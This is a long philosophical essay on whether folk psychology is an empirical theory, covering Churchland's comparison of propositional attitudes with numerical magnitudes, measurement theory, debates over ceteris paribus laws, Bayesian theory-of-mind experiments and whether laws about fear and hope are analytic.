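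Whether the argument also protects beliefs depends on deVries's distinction between expressing an intention and attributing one. When the woman says "I shall take the umbrella", she commits herself to doing something, and no report on her brain could replace that commitment. When her neighbor says that she took it because she expected rain and intended to stay dry, he is describing and explaining her. Sellars made science the measure of description and explanation, so his argument about "we shall" cannot protect the neighbor's explanation. It protects intentions only as commitments, and it may protect beliefs in the same limited way, since a woman who says that it will rain commits herself to a claim that others can challenge.

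Commitments require causes of some kind. If saying or thinking "I shall" never made a difference to what people did, nobody would have intentions. But what connects a commitment to an action need not be a belief or a desire as folk psychology describes them. Sellars based his view that thoughts really cause actions on a separate point, that a brain process could turn out to play the role of a thought. He was encouraged by what computers could do and by progress in neurophysiology, but he knew this was still speculative. If no brain process played that role, the woman could still commit herself to taking the umbrella, but her neighbor would be wrong about why she took it.

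## Whether propositional attitudes are like physical magnitudes

When the neighbor says the woman believed it would rain, he uses a proposition to say which belief she had. Propositions are abstract and have no place or weight, so some philosophers have concluded that beliefs must be quite unlike anything in physics. Churchland drew the opposite conclusion, because physicists also use abstract objects, numbers, to say what state a body is in.

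### Numerical attitudes

Churchland gave the name "numerical attitudes" to expressions such as "has a mass in kilograms of n". He compared them with "believes that p" and "fears that p", and found three similarities:

- Filling the slot makes a predicate. "Has a mass in kilograms of 2" is true of some things and false of others, and so is "believes that it will rain".
- The resulting states are related as the numbers or propositions are. A mass of 4 kilograms is twice a mass of 2 because 4 is twice 2. The belief that it will rain all day is inconsistent with the belief that it will be dry by noon because the two propositions are inconsistent.
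- We can generalize over whatever fills the slot, and so state laws about every number or every proposition.

His example of a physical law, which he numbered (1), relates force to acceleration:

(1) For every body x and all numbers m and f, if m is the mass of x and f is the net force acting on it, then the acceleration of x is f/m.

If a cart has a mass of 2 kilograms and the net force on it is 10 newtons, it accelerates at 5 meters per second per second. Newton's second law covers every cart because it uses division, a relation among numbers. Similarly, the principle that people draw simple conclusions from their beliefs covers beliefs on every subject because it uses a logical relation among propositions. Churchland thought folk psychology and mathematical physics had the same structure and differed only in the abstract things they used. On this view, the fact that beliefs are about things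 reflects how folk psychology classifies them and is not a mystery of nature.

The comparison faces a grammatical difficulty because "2" names a number, but "it will rain" is a sentence and not a name. Churchland's simplest solution was to treat a sentence in this position as naming a proposition. "If … then" would combine two such names into the name of a complex proposition, much as "+" combines "2" and "3" into "2 + 3". He mentioned other solutions and thought his argument did not depend on which one was chosen.

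### How numbers measure things

Measurement theory explains how numbers can describe things that are not numbers. In the version that Elliott (2024), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, presents, it begins with a structure among the things themselves. For example, one rod can be at least as long as another, and we can lay two rods end to end. Numbers have a similar structure, since one can be at least as great as another and we can add them. To measure length, we map each length L to a number φ(L) in a way that preserves the structure:

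- L is at least as long as L′ if and only if φ(L) ≥ φ(L′).
- The number for L and L′ laid end to end is φ(L) + φ(L′).

A representation theorem gives conditions under which such a mapping exists. For length, one condition is that if rod A is at least as long as rod B, and B is at least as long as rod C, then A is at least as long as C. A uniqueness result shows how much the possible mappings can differ. Any two mappings for length differ only in their unit, so a rod that is twice as long as another in meters is also twice as long in inches.

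The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales for temperature differ in both their unit and their zero. To convert from one to the other, we use the formula F = 1.8C + 32. Elliott gives these examples:

| | Celsius | Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|
| Water freezes | 0 | 32 |
| Record high in Antarctica | 19.8 | 68 |
| Record high in Australia | 50.7 | 123 |
| Water boils | 100 | 212 |

The Australian record temperature is more than twice the Antarctic one in Celsius but less than twice in Fahrenheit, so whether it is "twice as hot" depends on the scale. But on both scales the Australian record is just over halfway from freezing to boiling, because ratios between differences stay the same. Elliott calls a numerical relation meaningful if it picks out the same relation among the things measured on every acceptable scale of a given type. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, on which we can choose only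 the zero and the unit.

### Measuring what someone wants

Economists and decision theorists measure desires on an interval scale too, using a number called utility. Suppose the woman's favorite outcome is to arrive dry with her hands free, and her least favorite is to arrive soaked. We can give these any two numbers, as long as the better outcome gets the larger one. We will use 1 and 0.

Next we offer her a choice between arriving dry but carrying an umbrella, for certain, and a gamble on a wheel that gives her the best outcome or the worst. We adjust the odds until she does not care which she gets. Suppose this happens when the gamble has an 80 percent chance of the best outcome. Carrying the umbrella then has a utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. If sharing a friend's umbrella and arriving damp is worth a 40 percent chance to her, its utility is 0.4. Someone who chose 30 and 10 for the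 best and worst outcomes would get different numbers from the same choices:

| | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, hands free | 1 | 30 |
| Dry, carrying an umbrella | 0.8 | 26 |
| Damp, sharing an umbrella | 0.4 | 18 |
| Soaked | 0 | 10 |

It is a mistake to say that she wants to carry her own umbrella twice as much as she wants to share one, because that is true only on the first scale. But on both scales, going from soaked to damp is as big an improvement for her as going from damp to carrying her own umbrella.

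Both scales also give the same predictions. Suppose no friend is around and she thinks the chance of rain is r. On the first scale, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 1 − r and taking it has 0.8, so she should take it if r is more than 0.2. On the second scale, leaving it has 30 − 20r and taking it has 26, so the threshold is again 0.2. If we found her unable to decide whether to take it, we could infer that she thought the chance of rain was 0.2.

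This procedure assumes that she knows the odds on the wheel. Frank Ramsey, who also devised the Ramsey sentence, showed how to measure beliefs and desires without that assumption. Suppose she would rather arrive dry than soaked, and a coin toss will decide which happens. If she does not care which side of the coin gets her there dry, and the coin does not otherwise matter to her, she must think heads and tails equally likely. Ramsey used such even chances to find equal differences in desire, and then used those to measure other beliefs.

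Elliott compares jointly measuring beliefs and desires to measuring temperature and humidity by the discomfort they cause together. He warns against concluding, as a behaviorist might, that beliefs are nothing but patterns of choice. Nobody concludes that mass depends on momentum just because mass and velocity together determine momentum.

The claim that the woman has utilities could be false. If she preferred sharing an umbrella to carrying one, carrying one to getting soaked, and getting soaked to sharing one, no utility scale would fit her preferences, because the utility of sharing would have to be greater than itself. In this respect, her desires can be studied empirically, just as temperatures can.

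However, the example does not establish Churchland's parallel. The numbers measure how much the woman wants something or how confident she is of it, but we used sentences to say what she wants and what she is confident of. Elliott likewise assumes that degrees of belief have propositions as their contents. For Churchland's parallel to hold, propositions would have to measure beliefs the way numbers measure temperatures.

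### Beliefs without inner sentences

Several philosophers have proposed that propositional attitudes are like physical magnitudes. In *Measurement-Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* (2011), Robert Matthews traces the idea to Churchland, Hartry Field, Robert Stalnaker, Daniel Dennett and Davidson, writing in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Stalnaker thought of temperatures as a family of properties, arranged so that we can pick one out by giving a number. If beliefs form a family with the right arrangement, we can pick one out by giving a proposition. Just as a body at 30 degrees does not contain the number 30, someone who believes it will rain need not contain the proposition that it will rain, or a sentence that expresses it.

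*What Do Propositions Measure in Folk Psychology* (Weatherall 1996) examines an argument that if using propositions in folk psychology is no more puzzling than using numbers in physics, we do not need to posit inner sentences to explain it. If the argument succeeds, it would remove one reason for believing in a language of thought.

Davidson used the analogy to argue that we can describe states of mind without supposing that there are special objects the mind contemplates. In *The Myth of the Subjective*, he compares a belief to a sunburn, which we identify by its relation to the sun, although it is a condition of the skin and does not include the sun. According to *Measuring the Mental*, Davidson also used the analogy to extend Quine's thesis that translation is indeterminate. Two interpreters might use different sentences to say what a foreigner believes and both be right, just as a Celsius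 thermometer can read 20 and a Fahrenheit thermometer 68 in the same room.

Matthews (2007) developed the idea at book length in *The measure of mind*. He argued against what he called the Received View, that to believe something is to have an inner representation that expresses it and plays the right part in the mind's computations. He held instead that attitudes are aptitudes for thought and behavior, which have real effects but are not entities in the mind. This resembles Ryle's account of belief as a disposition, except that Ryle did not think dispositions were causes.

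Matthews warns against assuming that attitudes share the features of the language we use to describe them. Length illustrates the mistake. Two equal rods laid end to end measure twice as much as one in meters, but this depends on the scale. Elliott describes a "schmeter" scale on which we multiply the numbers for two rods instead of adding them, so one meter is 2 schmeters, two meters is 4, and four meters is 16. This scale describes the rods just as accurately, although doubling a length squares its number. Similarly, "she believes that it will rain" contains a sentence with a subject and a verb, but her belief may have no such parts.

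This makes beliefs harder to eliminate. If Inspector Clouseau's memory were a network in which no separate state corresponded to his belief about the train, the Received View would be wrong about him. But he could still have an aptitude to reason and act as people with that belief do. So the analogy Churchland used to show that folk psychology is a theory also helps to defend folk psychology against one kind of evidence from neuroscience.

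The analogy with physical magnitudes leaves open whether there are sentences in the head. A digital thermometer has a temperature and also contains numerals that represent one. Likewise, people could have beliefs that we measure with propositions and also have inner sentences. To decide whether they have inner sentences, we need evidence about how thinking works.

### Crane's objection

Tim Crane argued in 1990 that the analogy fails because propositions have nothing like a unit. A bag of sugar weighs 1 kilogram or 2.2 pounds, and we can use either number without changing the weight we attribute to it. We cannot swap one proposition for another in this way, because the belief that it will rain and the belief that it will snow are different beliefs.

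Crane allowed that sentences are more like numbers. Fred's belief that snow is white is the same belief whether we describe it with an Italian sentence or a German one, so choosing a language is like choosing a unit. But Crane thought the two sentences express the same proposition, and that this proposition is essential to Fred's belief.

Joseph Melia replied that the choice of a proposition can be arbitrary too. Some philosophers think of the proposition that Ann loves Bob as an ordered list of a relation and two people, which we could write as ⟨Ann, loving, Bob⟩ or ⟨loving, Ann, Bob⟩. These are different abstract objects, but either will do for describing Fred's belief that Ann loves Bob. Crane (1992), in *Numbers and Propositions*, accepted this but did not think it mattered. The two lists play the same role, since they are true in the same circumstances and represent the world in the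 same way. Numbers allow a similar choice, because mathematicians can identify the number 3 with either of two different sets. Once we have made these choices, we still have to pick a unit to measure the sugar, but we have no further choice to make for the belief.

I think Crane is right about this difference if beliefs have definite contents, as most people assume. Davidson could deny the assumption, since he thought two interpreters could describe the same person equally well with sentences that are not translations of each other. An opponent of the analogy would then have to show that only one of the interpreters could be right.

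It is also unclear how much follows from the difference. Crane concluded that belief probably is a real relation to a proposition, as being a son is a real relation to one particular father. He worried about how a belief can have effects if it is a relation to something abstract, and thought the comparison with temperature could not solve this problem. But some measurements use what Elliott calls an absolute scale, on which only one mapping is possible. If we count the eggs in a basket one by one, twelve may be the only correct number, but the basket's effects do not depend on a relation to that number. So a belief could have just one correct proposition without really consisting in a relation to it.

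Green (1999), by contrast, argues in *Attitude ascription's affinity to measurement* that if being related to a proposition is only an artifact of our system of description, then so are belief and desire. The umbrella example raises part of this worry. The woman's indecision at the door could mean that she thinks rain unlikely but hates getting soaked, or that she thinks it likely but does not much mind. Her choices on the wheel can show which is true, provided that she cares about each outcome the same amount however it comes about. So the division between belief and desire need not be arbitrary, but it depends on assumptions about how the two combine.

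### Entailment and what people ought to believe

Another difference is that attitudes do not always inherit the logical relations between propositions, as they are supposed to. A body with a mass of 2 kilograms cannot also have a mass of 3. But the woman might believe that it will rain all day and also, without noticing the conflict, that the washing will be dry by noon because the sun will be out. She can also fail to believe what her beliefs entail. There seem to be logical norms for what she ought to believe, or at least for what she ought not to believe together, but no arithmetical norms for what mass a body ought to have.

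One might reply that every measurement involves some idealization. Elliott mentions a series of objects in which each is longer than the last by too little for anyone to notice. Observers will judge each one equal to its neighbor, even though the last is much longer than the first. We attribute this mismatch to the observers and still think that the lengths themselves fit the numbers perfectly, whereas when the woman has inconsistent beliefs, the mismatch is in her.

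The problem is more serious if a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Stalnaker thought of propositions this way, and Elliott does so for simplicity. All logical truths are then the same proposition, since they are true in every world. Anyone who believes that it will either rain or not rain would therefore believe every logical truth, including those too long to read. Nobody does, so people's beliefs fit this structure only roughly.

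Churchland can still say that the laws of folk psychology only describe how people usually think. But then the laws cannot simply copy the relations among propositions, and he must find out which of those relations people's beliefs actually follow. Matthews considers a related argument in a 2017 reply to Gurpreet Rattan, listed on PhilPapers. He asks whether attitudes must be relations to propositions to have a normative side, or whether a measurement account can explain that side equally well. Even if it can, attitudes still differ from mass, because an account of how we measure mass does not have to explain how a body could fall short of a standard.

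### The missing structure

When we measure length, addition represents laying rods end to end, which we can describe without using numbers. To complete the analogy, we would have to describe the structure of people's beliefs without using propositions, and then prove that it maps onto the structure of propositions. Matthews's book informally sketches such a representation theorem and discusses the "uniqueness problem" of when two descriptions attribute the same attitude. Decision theorists have proved exact representation theorems, but these assign numbers to attitudes whose contents are already given.

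The mapping has to preserve natural relations that matter apart from the mapping itself. Elliott points out that we can assign numbers to lengths at random and then define a relation that holds between two lengths whenever the first has the larger number. The mapping would preserve this relation, but only because we defined the relation to fit. For beliefs, a natural relation might be that one state tends to produce another, or that two states together tend to produce an action. These are the relations in Lewis's platitudes and Churchland's laws, so we need to know that many of those generalizations are at least roughly true before we can claim that propositions measure anything in people.

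### Form and truth

Churchland's parallel is good evidence that folk psychology's use of propositions does not disqualify it as a theory. People can state general principles about beliefs by referring to propositions, just as physicists state laws by referring to numbers, and neither propositions nor numbers have to be inside the things they are used to describe. This answers the objection that science cannot study beliefs because of the grammar of "believes that".

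But Churchland also said that folk psychology is obviously a theory, and he meant an empirical one. The form of its principles cannot show that it is empirical. In Euclidean geometry, for example, the interior angles of a polygon with n sides add up to (n − 2) × 180 degrees. This principle also has a slot for a number, generalizes over everything that could fill it, and uses arithmetic, but it is a theorem, so no survey of polygons could refute it.

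An empirical theory with this form can also be false. Believers in caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, could describe a body as containing n units of it, and they had laws about how the units moved. If someone mixes a kilogram of water at 80 degrees with a kilogram at 20, the mixture settles at about 50. They explained this by saying the hot water lost as much caloric as the cold water gained. The arithmetic was right, and physicists still use it, but they now apply it to energy because caloric doesn't exist. Propositions could similarly remain useful for predicting what people will do, even if the states that produce their behavior are very different from beliefs as folk psychology describes them. Matthews could then say that people have beliefs as long as they have the right aptitudes, while Churchland could compare beliefs to caloric.

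## Whether generalizations with exceptions can be laws

Churchland gave his laws of folk psychology the same form as Newton's second law, but two of his four laws explicitly allow for exceptions and Newton's does not. His law about drawing simple conclusions holds "barring confusion, distraction, etc.", and his law about acting on desires holds "barring conflicting desires or preferred strategies". Davidson thought psychology could have no strict laws, but it may still have looser ones if a generalization that needs such a qualification can be a law.

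### False or empty

Suppose a thirsty man has a glass of water in front of him but doesn't drink it, because his surgeon has told him not to drink before his operation. He is a counterexample to the generalization that thirsty people drink when water is within reach, and one counterexample makes an unhedged generalization false. We can add "unless something interferes". But if this covers anything that keeps people from drinking, we are saying only that thirsty people drink unless they don't, which is true whatever people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) traces this dilemma to Hempel.

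One solution would be to replace the hedge with a complete list of exceptions. Churchland's six conditions for action attempt this, and they deal with the patient, whose wish for a safe operation overrides his wish for water. But a man could meet all six conditions, take a phone call and forget about the glass. We could add forgetting to the list, but other exceptions would turn up. The same is true of the generalization that birds can fly, according to the encyclopedia, since any finite list of things that keep birds on the ground will leave some out. Churchland concedes with an "etc." that his own list is incomplete.

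Taken literally, "other things being equal" suggests a comparison. Of two people who differ only in how thirsty they are, the thirstier will drink more. A psychologist could test this by giving salted nuts to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers and unsalted nuts to the rest. Random choice tends to make the two halves alike even in ways nobody has thought of. However, Churchland's laws are about what a person will do, so they require interfering factors to be absent, not just equal. For example, if all the volunteers had been told not to drink before an operation, other things would be equal, but none of them would drink.

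### Fodor's completing conditions

Jerry Fodor accepted that psychologists could not list all the exceptions in psychological terms, but he thought that neurologists, or ultimately physicists, might be able to explain them. In a passage that Fenton-Glynn quotes, Fodor held that hedged laws, like strict laws, have a kind of natural necessity, but allow exceptions.

In 1991 Fodor tried to say when a hedged law is true. A realizer of thirst is a physical state that amounts to being thirsty on a particular occasion. A completer for that realizer is a further condition that, together with it, is strictly sufficient for drinking, though neither is sufficient alone. On the simplest version of the account, it is a law that thirsty people drink, ceteris paribus, if and only if every realizer of thirst has a completer for drinking.

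The patient is then not a counterexample. His thirst consists in some state of his brain and body, and he would have drunk the water if the rest of his brain had been in a suitable condition, without the memory of the surgeon's warning. The law is not empty either, since it would be false if nothing added to thirst could produce drinking.

Stephen Schiffer objected that very different physical states could realize the same mental state, and that probably not all of them have completers. For example, an injury might change a woman's brain so that her thirst could never lead her to drink, whatever else was true of her. Fodor agreed and weakened the condition so that a realizer may lack a completer for one law if it has completers for many other laws about the same mental state. Her case would not refute the law about drinking if her thirst still made her complain of a dry mouth, think about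 water and stare at the glass.

Peter Mott replied in 1992 that the weaker condition makes it a law that thirsty people eat salt, ceteris paribus. Even if no realizer of thirst has a completer for eating salt, these realizers have completers for many other laws about thirst, which is all Fodor now requires. Fodor could avoid this result by also requiring that enough realizers have completers for the effect in question.

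James Woodward raised a problem that this change does not solve. On accounts like Fodor's, for any rate we choose, it is a law that charged particles accelerate at that rate, ceteris paribus. Some electric field would, together with a particle's charge, produce exactly that acceleration, and neither the field nor the charge would do so alone. It is just as easy to find completers that, together with thirst, lead to eating salt. If someone has promised a man a large sum for eating salt whenever he is thirsty, his thirst and the promise may together be enough to make him eat it, though neither would be alone. Fodor's condition therefore does not ensure that thirst normally has anything to do with eating salt.

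### Explaining each exception

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey (1995) compared stating a hedged law to writing a check. The person who states it promises to explain every exception by something other than the law itself, and if he cannot, the check was worthless. In slightly simplified form, they held that "ceteris paribus, As are Bs" is true and not empty if and only if:

1. "A" and "B" are otherwise the kind of terms that belong in laws.
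2. Every A either is B, or fails to be B because of some factor for which we could find independent evidence.
3. The hedged law itself explains something.

We can keep the promise in the patient's case because he also refused breakfast, and there may be a letter from the hospital. We would break it if our only evidence for a conflicting desire were the full glass. Requiring other evidence is a clear improvement on saying that thirsty people drink unless they don't.

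But the condition still lets in too much. Earman and Roberts (1999) showed this in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* with the supposed law that all spherical bodies conduct electricity, ceteris paribus. A wooden ball does not conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and we can study that structure independently. The same goes for every other ball that fails to conduct, although being spherical has nothing to do with conducting. Gerhard Schurz's example was that if a person looks to the right, she will see a kangaroo. Whenever she doesn't, we can explain why. Similarly, a thirsty man's dislike of salt explains why he doesn't eat any, and we could confirm the dislike when he isn't thirsty.

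Pietroski and Rey might appeal to their third condition, since being round is not why a copper ball conducts. But then their account relies mostly on this condition, and to apply it we must already be able to tell which generalizations explain things.

Their account also makes hedged laws depend on determinism. If chance partly determined whether a thirsty man reached for the glass, there might be no explanation for why he failed to on one occasion. The claim that thirsty people drink, ceteris paribus, would then be false, even if they nearly always did.

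### Shared understanding and mechanisms

A hedge can also get its meaning from what its users take for granted. In an example from Lange (2002), a woman claims that she can run a four-minute mile. Each time she fails, she adds an exception, first for this track and then for sunny Tuesdays in March. She soon turns out not to have committed herself to anything. Lange thinks scientists' hedges are different, because people trained in a science share an understanding of which exceptions count.

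By this standard the hedge about thirst has a reasonably clear meaning. Most people would accept a surgeon's orders, a religious fast or a suspicion of poison as a reason for not drinking, but not the day of the week. A shared understanding of the exceptions can give a hedged generalization a meaning without making it true. Astrologers, for example, could also agree on which excuses to accept for a failed horoscope.

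Strevens (2012), in *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges*, proposes that the hedge gets its content from a causal mechanism, even if nobody yet knows how the mechanism works. His example is that printing money causes inflation, ceteris paribus. Printing money can fail to cause inflation, for instance if people hoard the new money in mattresses. Such failures happen because the conditions the mechanism needs are missing, because something interferes with it, or because something else reverses its effect. An economist who uses the hedge excludes all these cases, including those she could not list, just as someone can talk about gold without being able to distinguish it from every imitation.

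This proposal explains why there is a law that thirsty people drink but no law that they eat salt. Presumably some mechanism leads thirsty people to drink, but none normally leads them to eat salt. The proposal also makes the hedges of folk psychology depend on a mechanism by which beliefs and desires produce actions, and Churchland doubts that there is one. Strevens asks what happens when scientists intend to describe a mechanism that does not exist, such as the one by which burning things were supposed to consume phlogiston. Churchland's hedged laws have the same problem if there is no mechanism linking beliefs and desires to actions.

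### Woodward's invariance under intervention

Woodward, partly in work with Christopher Hitchcock, gave up the search for hidden completions and argued that a generalization can explain something only if it describes how one thing would change if we changed another. We can write such a generalization as Y = f(X), where X might be how thirsty someone is and Y how much he drinks. An intervention on X changes X without relying on X's usual causes, and changes other things only through its effect on X. The generalization is invariant if Y = f(X) holds for at least two values of X when interventions set X to those values.

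The experiment with salted nuts comes close to such an intervention. If the nuts make people thirstier and people drink more as a result, in roughly the amounts predicted, the relation between thirst and drinking is invariant. The patient does not refute this, because the relation need not hold in every circumstance. The false laws fail the test, because making people thirstier does not make them eat salt, and hammering a copper ball into a cube does not stop it from conducting.

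Invariance comes in degrees, since a relation can hold over a wider or narrower range of changes. Woodward's example is the assumption in economics that people act in their own interest. Drugs or brain surgery could make people behave differently, but economists seldom care about that. They want the relation to hold when people's information or the prices they face change. Similarly, people who explain actions by beliefs want to know whether the woman would have left her umbrella at home if she had seen a better forecast, not what she would have done after a stroke.

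Lange thinks invariance under two interventions is too weak to distinguish laws from accidents. Woodward could reply that a relation that holds over such a narrow range explains correspondingly little. It is also hard to change one belief without directly changing others. A friend who tells the woman that it will rain also shows her that he wants her to take an umbrella, so if she takes one, we do not know whether she did so because she expected rain.

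If Woodward is right, Churchland was wrong to think that explanations of action presuppose laws in the traditional sense. Experiments could still undermine folk psychology by showing that changing people's beliefs does not change their behavior as expected, but exceptions alone would not refute it. If its generalizations fail for people with brain injuries, that shows that they have a limited range.

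### Whether physics needs hedges too

Folk psychology would have less to apologize for if the laws of physics also needed hedges. Lipton, in *All Else Being Equal*, held that most laws are ceteris paribus laws because "the world is a messy place". Nancy Cartwright gave the example of Snell's law, which describes how light bends when it passes from one transparent material into another:

sin θ₁ / sin θ₂ = n₂ / n₁

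Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles between the ray and a line perpendicular to the surface, and n₁ and n₂ measure how much each material slows light. Light that enters water (n = 1.33) from air (n = 1.00) at 45 degrees continues at about 32 degrees. But the law applies only to materials that have the same optical properties in every direction. In a calcite crystal the ray splits in two, and one of the two rays generally does not obey the law. Cartwright argued that Snell's law is false without a qualification, and that with one it covers only a few special cases.

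Physicists nevertheless use such laws to explain what happens in less tidy conditions. Cartwright concluded that the laws describe capacities, which things keep from one situation to another. John Stuart Mill had held a similar view in the nineteenth century. A rising balloon is not an exception to the law that heavy bodies tend to fall, because its weight still pulls it down while the air pushes it up. Similarly, we could say that thirst always tends to make people drink, even when caution outweighs it.

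Earman and Roberts objected that citing a tendency does not explain an event if, for all we know, something else may have outweighed that tendency. Physicists can answer this objection for forces because they know how to add forces together. If a balloon weighs 10 newtons and the air pushes it up with 12, the net force is 2 newtons upward. Everyday psychology has no comparable rule for working out the combined effect of thirst and caution.

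Earman and Roberts also denied that the fundamental laws of physics contain hedges. Newton's second law relates a body's acceleration to the total force on it, so an extra force is not an exception to it. The claim that planets move in ellipses does need a hedge, because planets also pull on one another. But that hedge is an assumption physicists make when they apply the laws to a particular planet, not part of the laws. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) said that hedged laws do not exist.

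They seem to be right about Newton's law, so the likeness Churchland saw between it and his own laws is only partial. Physicists can also explain exceptions to Snell's law in the terms of physics, whereas folk psychology can explain why the patient did not drink but not why someone with a brain injury did not. Yet a lack of vitamin C also causes scurvy only ceteris paribus, and nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that vitamin C exists. If hedged generalizations cannot be laws, then biology and economics have few laws or none, and a lack of laws in folk psychology would give us no special reason to doubt that there are beliefs.

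### A planner who is only roughly rational

A simpler way to allow for exceptions is to say that most thirsty people drink when they can. Schurz defends this reading for the life sciences by arguing from evolution that animals whose thirst seldom led them to drink would have died out, so the normal result must also be the usual one. But we can't infer from "most" which people will be the exceptions, or how surprised we should be by one.

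Cognitive scientists have built models that do. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, assume that people usually, but not always, choose actions that lead efficiently to their goals in the world as they believe it to be. The probability of an action a is

P(a) = exp(−β × Q(a)) / [sum of exp(−β × Q) over all available actions].

Q(a) is the estimated cost of the best plan for reaching the goal after taking a, given what the person believes. The number β measures how reliably he chooses lower-cost plans. If β is 0, he chooses at random, and if it is very large, he almost always takes the option with the lowest estimated cost.

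Suppose a man wants water and believes that the glass on the table is full. Reaching for it takes 1 unit of effort, and walking to the kitchen tap takes 3. If β is 1, he has about an 88 percent chance of reaching for the glass and about a 12 percent chance of walking to the kitchen. One walk to the kitchen would not refute the model, but many such choices would count against it.

An observer can also infer what the patient believes from what he does. Suppose she starts out thinking he is equally likely to believe the glass is full or empty. If he thinks it is empty, reaching for it first would take 4 units in all, so there is about a 73 percent chance that he will go straight to the kitchen. When she sees him do so, the probability that he thinks the glass is empty is, by Bayes's rule, 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or about 86 percent. She can infer goals in the same way. If the patient leaves a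 full glass untouched, it becomes more likely that he has some goal other than drinking.

The formula contains no "etc.", but the person applying it must choose which goals, beliefs and actions to include. If the man faints on his way to the glass, a model that includes only reaching and walking is of no use. So the modeler still assumes that nothing else interferes, much as a physicist does when she treats a planet as if only the sun pulled on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Heidi Maibom and Peter Godfrey-Smith have proposed that folk psychology itself is a model in this sense. People would then build simplified cases out of beliefs, desires and actions, without relying on laws.

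### Doors, keys and boxes

Ying and colleagues tested whether their model matches the way people attribute beliefs. They showed participants animations of a player moving through a maze to collect one of four gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, which each needed a key of the same color as the door. Keys might be hidden in boxes, and the player knew where they were, but the participants did not. Each of the 100 participants rated nine of the 18 puzzles. At several points they marked which gems the player might be after, and rated statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1" from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true).

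In one puzzle the player picks up a red key, which helps her reach only one of the gems. She also needs a blue key to reach that gem, but she walks past box 1 without opening it. The participants concluded that she did not believe box 1 held a blue key, and the model's output matched their conclusion.

Across all the puzzles, the model's judgments correlated at 0.93 with people's judgments about goals and at 0.92 with their ratings of beliefs, where 1 would be a perfect match. A simpler model, in which the player always moves toward her gem and never detours for a key, did much worse, with correlations of 0.17 for goals and at most 0.19 for beliefs. So people seem to consider how beliefs and goals combine in a plan.

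Assuming that each statement was initially as likely as not gave the best match for beliefs. When the researchers instead treated every arrangement of keys as equally likely, the correlation fell to 0.86. That assumption makes "a red key in box 1 or box 2" initially more probable than "a red key in box 1", but participants did not seem to allow for this. They seemed to rate how much evidence there was for a statement rather than its overall probability.

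The player in that study could not be wrong about the keys. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) allowed for uncertainty and false beliefs. Using 20 new puzzles, 94 people rated statements about what the player believed now, and 104 rated statements about what she had believed at the start. Other volunteers had written the statements. The correlation between the ratings and the model was 0.76. It fell to 0.40 for a version without planning for keys, and to 0.10 for a version in which the player's beliefs were always true. The researchers had adjusted some of the full model's settings to match the ratings, including how confident a player must be to count as believing something, so its success was not entirely a prediction.

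These results support Churchland's view that people's attributions follow general patterns linking beliefs, goals and actions, but they do not show that people know the patterns as a theory. As the simulation theory suggests, someone might give the same ratings by imagining herself in the maze and asking what she would do. People also may not calculate as the model does, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that its calculations would become unmanageable with many possible beliefs.

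The results are also weak evidence about whether anyone has beliefs. The player was an animated figure, and in the second study the researchers varied its moves to suggest different states of mind. Participants' judgments about what the figure believed matched the model's output, although the figure presumably believed nothing. An eliminativist could accept every result in these studies as a fact about how people talk. To find out whether the model is true of people, researchers would have to let people play the game, show some of them what is in the boxes, and see whether their moves change as the model predicts.

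## Whether the generalizations are empirical or close to analytic

Suppose researchers show a player of the maze game that the key she needs is in box 1, but she walks past the box. As with the woman who walks out into the rain without her umbrella, they could count her as an exception to the generalization about wanting, believing and acting, or decide that she never wanted the gem. If nothing she did would make them count her as an exception, Churchland was wrong to call the generalization an empirical law.

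### Two tests

One way to test whether a generalization is analytic is to ask whether someone who understands the words could deny it. Nobody who understands "widow" could deny that widows have had a spouse, but someone who understands the Boyle–Charles law can correctly say that some gases depart from it.

We can also ask what we give up when a case seems to contradict a generalization. If a supposed widow turns out never to have married, we stop calling her a widow. When a gas at high pressure departs from the Boyle–Charles law, we still call it a gas and say that the law holds only approximately.

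This second test can mislead, because scientists often protect empirical laws too. Le Verrier, for example, kept Newton's laws and posited Neptune to explain the motion of Uranus. He later posited unseen matter near the sun to explain why Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers looked for a planet there and never found one, and in 1915 Einstein explained the shift with a new theory of gravity. So redescribing a case is a sign of analyticity only if we would do it whatever else we found out.

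### Fearing and wanting

According to Churchland's law about fear, anyone who fears that something is the case wants it not to be the case. A counterexample would be a person who fears that it will rain but has no wish for it to stay dry. A shopkeeper who says "I'm afraid we're closed" is only being polite, so he is not a counterexample. A student who fears that a distant university will accept her, but also wants it to, has conflicting desires, which the law allows. In *Respect for Thought* (edited by Lindstad, Stänicke and Valsiner, 2020), the philosopher Michael McEachrane mentions people with a phobia of spiders they know to be harmless. The law does not apply to them, because they are afraid of the spider and need not fear that anything is the case.

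A man who longs to die for his faith is a harder case. He fears that his captors will kill him tomorrow, but he says he does not want them to spare him. We would probably say that part of him wants to live, even if his fear were our only evidence for it. It is hard to think of a discovery that would make us say instead that he fears death without wanting at all to avoid it. By both tests, this law is close to analytic.

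Believing that one is in danger and wanting to escape it does not entail being afraid. McEachrane imagines a patient with terminal cancer who believes he is in grave danger and very much wants to escape it, but has resigned himself and feels no fear. This description is not contradictory. We can therefore infer a desire from a fear by knowing what "fear" means, but we have to observe people to learn when a desire and a belief will make them afraid.

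### Hoping and being pleased

Churchland's law about hope states without qualification that anyone who hopes that something is so and discovers that it is will be pleased. Suppose a man has hoped for months to get a certain job, but the offer arrives on the day of his brother's funeral and he feels nothing. Depression can have the same effect, as in McEachrane's example of someone who thinks a warm summer's day is good for him but cannot enjoy it. A person who describes such an experience has not misunderstood "hope".

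We also need not deny that the man hoped for the job, since he spent months preparing for it. We would sooner give up the law or qualify it to allow for grief and depression. A defender could say that being pleased about something only means being in favor of it. The law would then be harder to deny, but it would mean little more than that the man has not changed his mind. In the ordinary sense of "pleased", the law is empirical, and it is false as Churchland states it.

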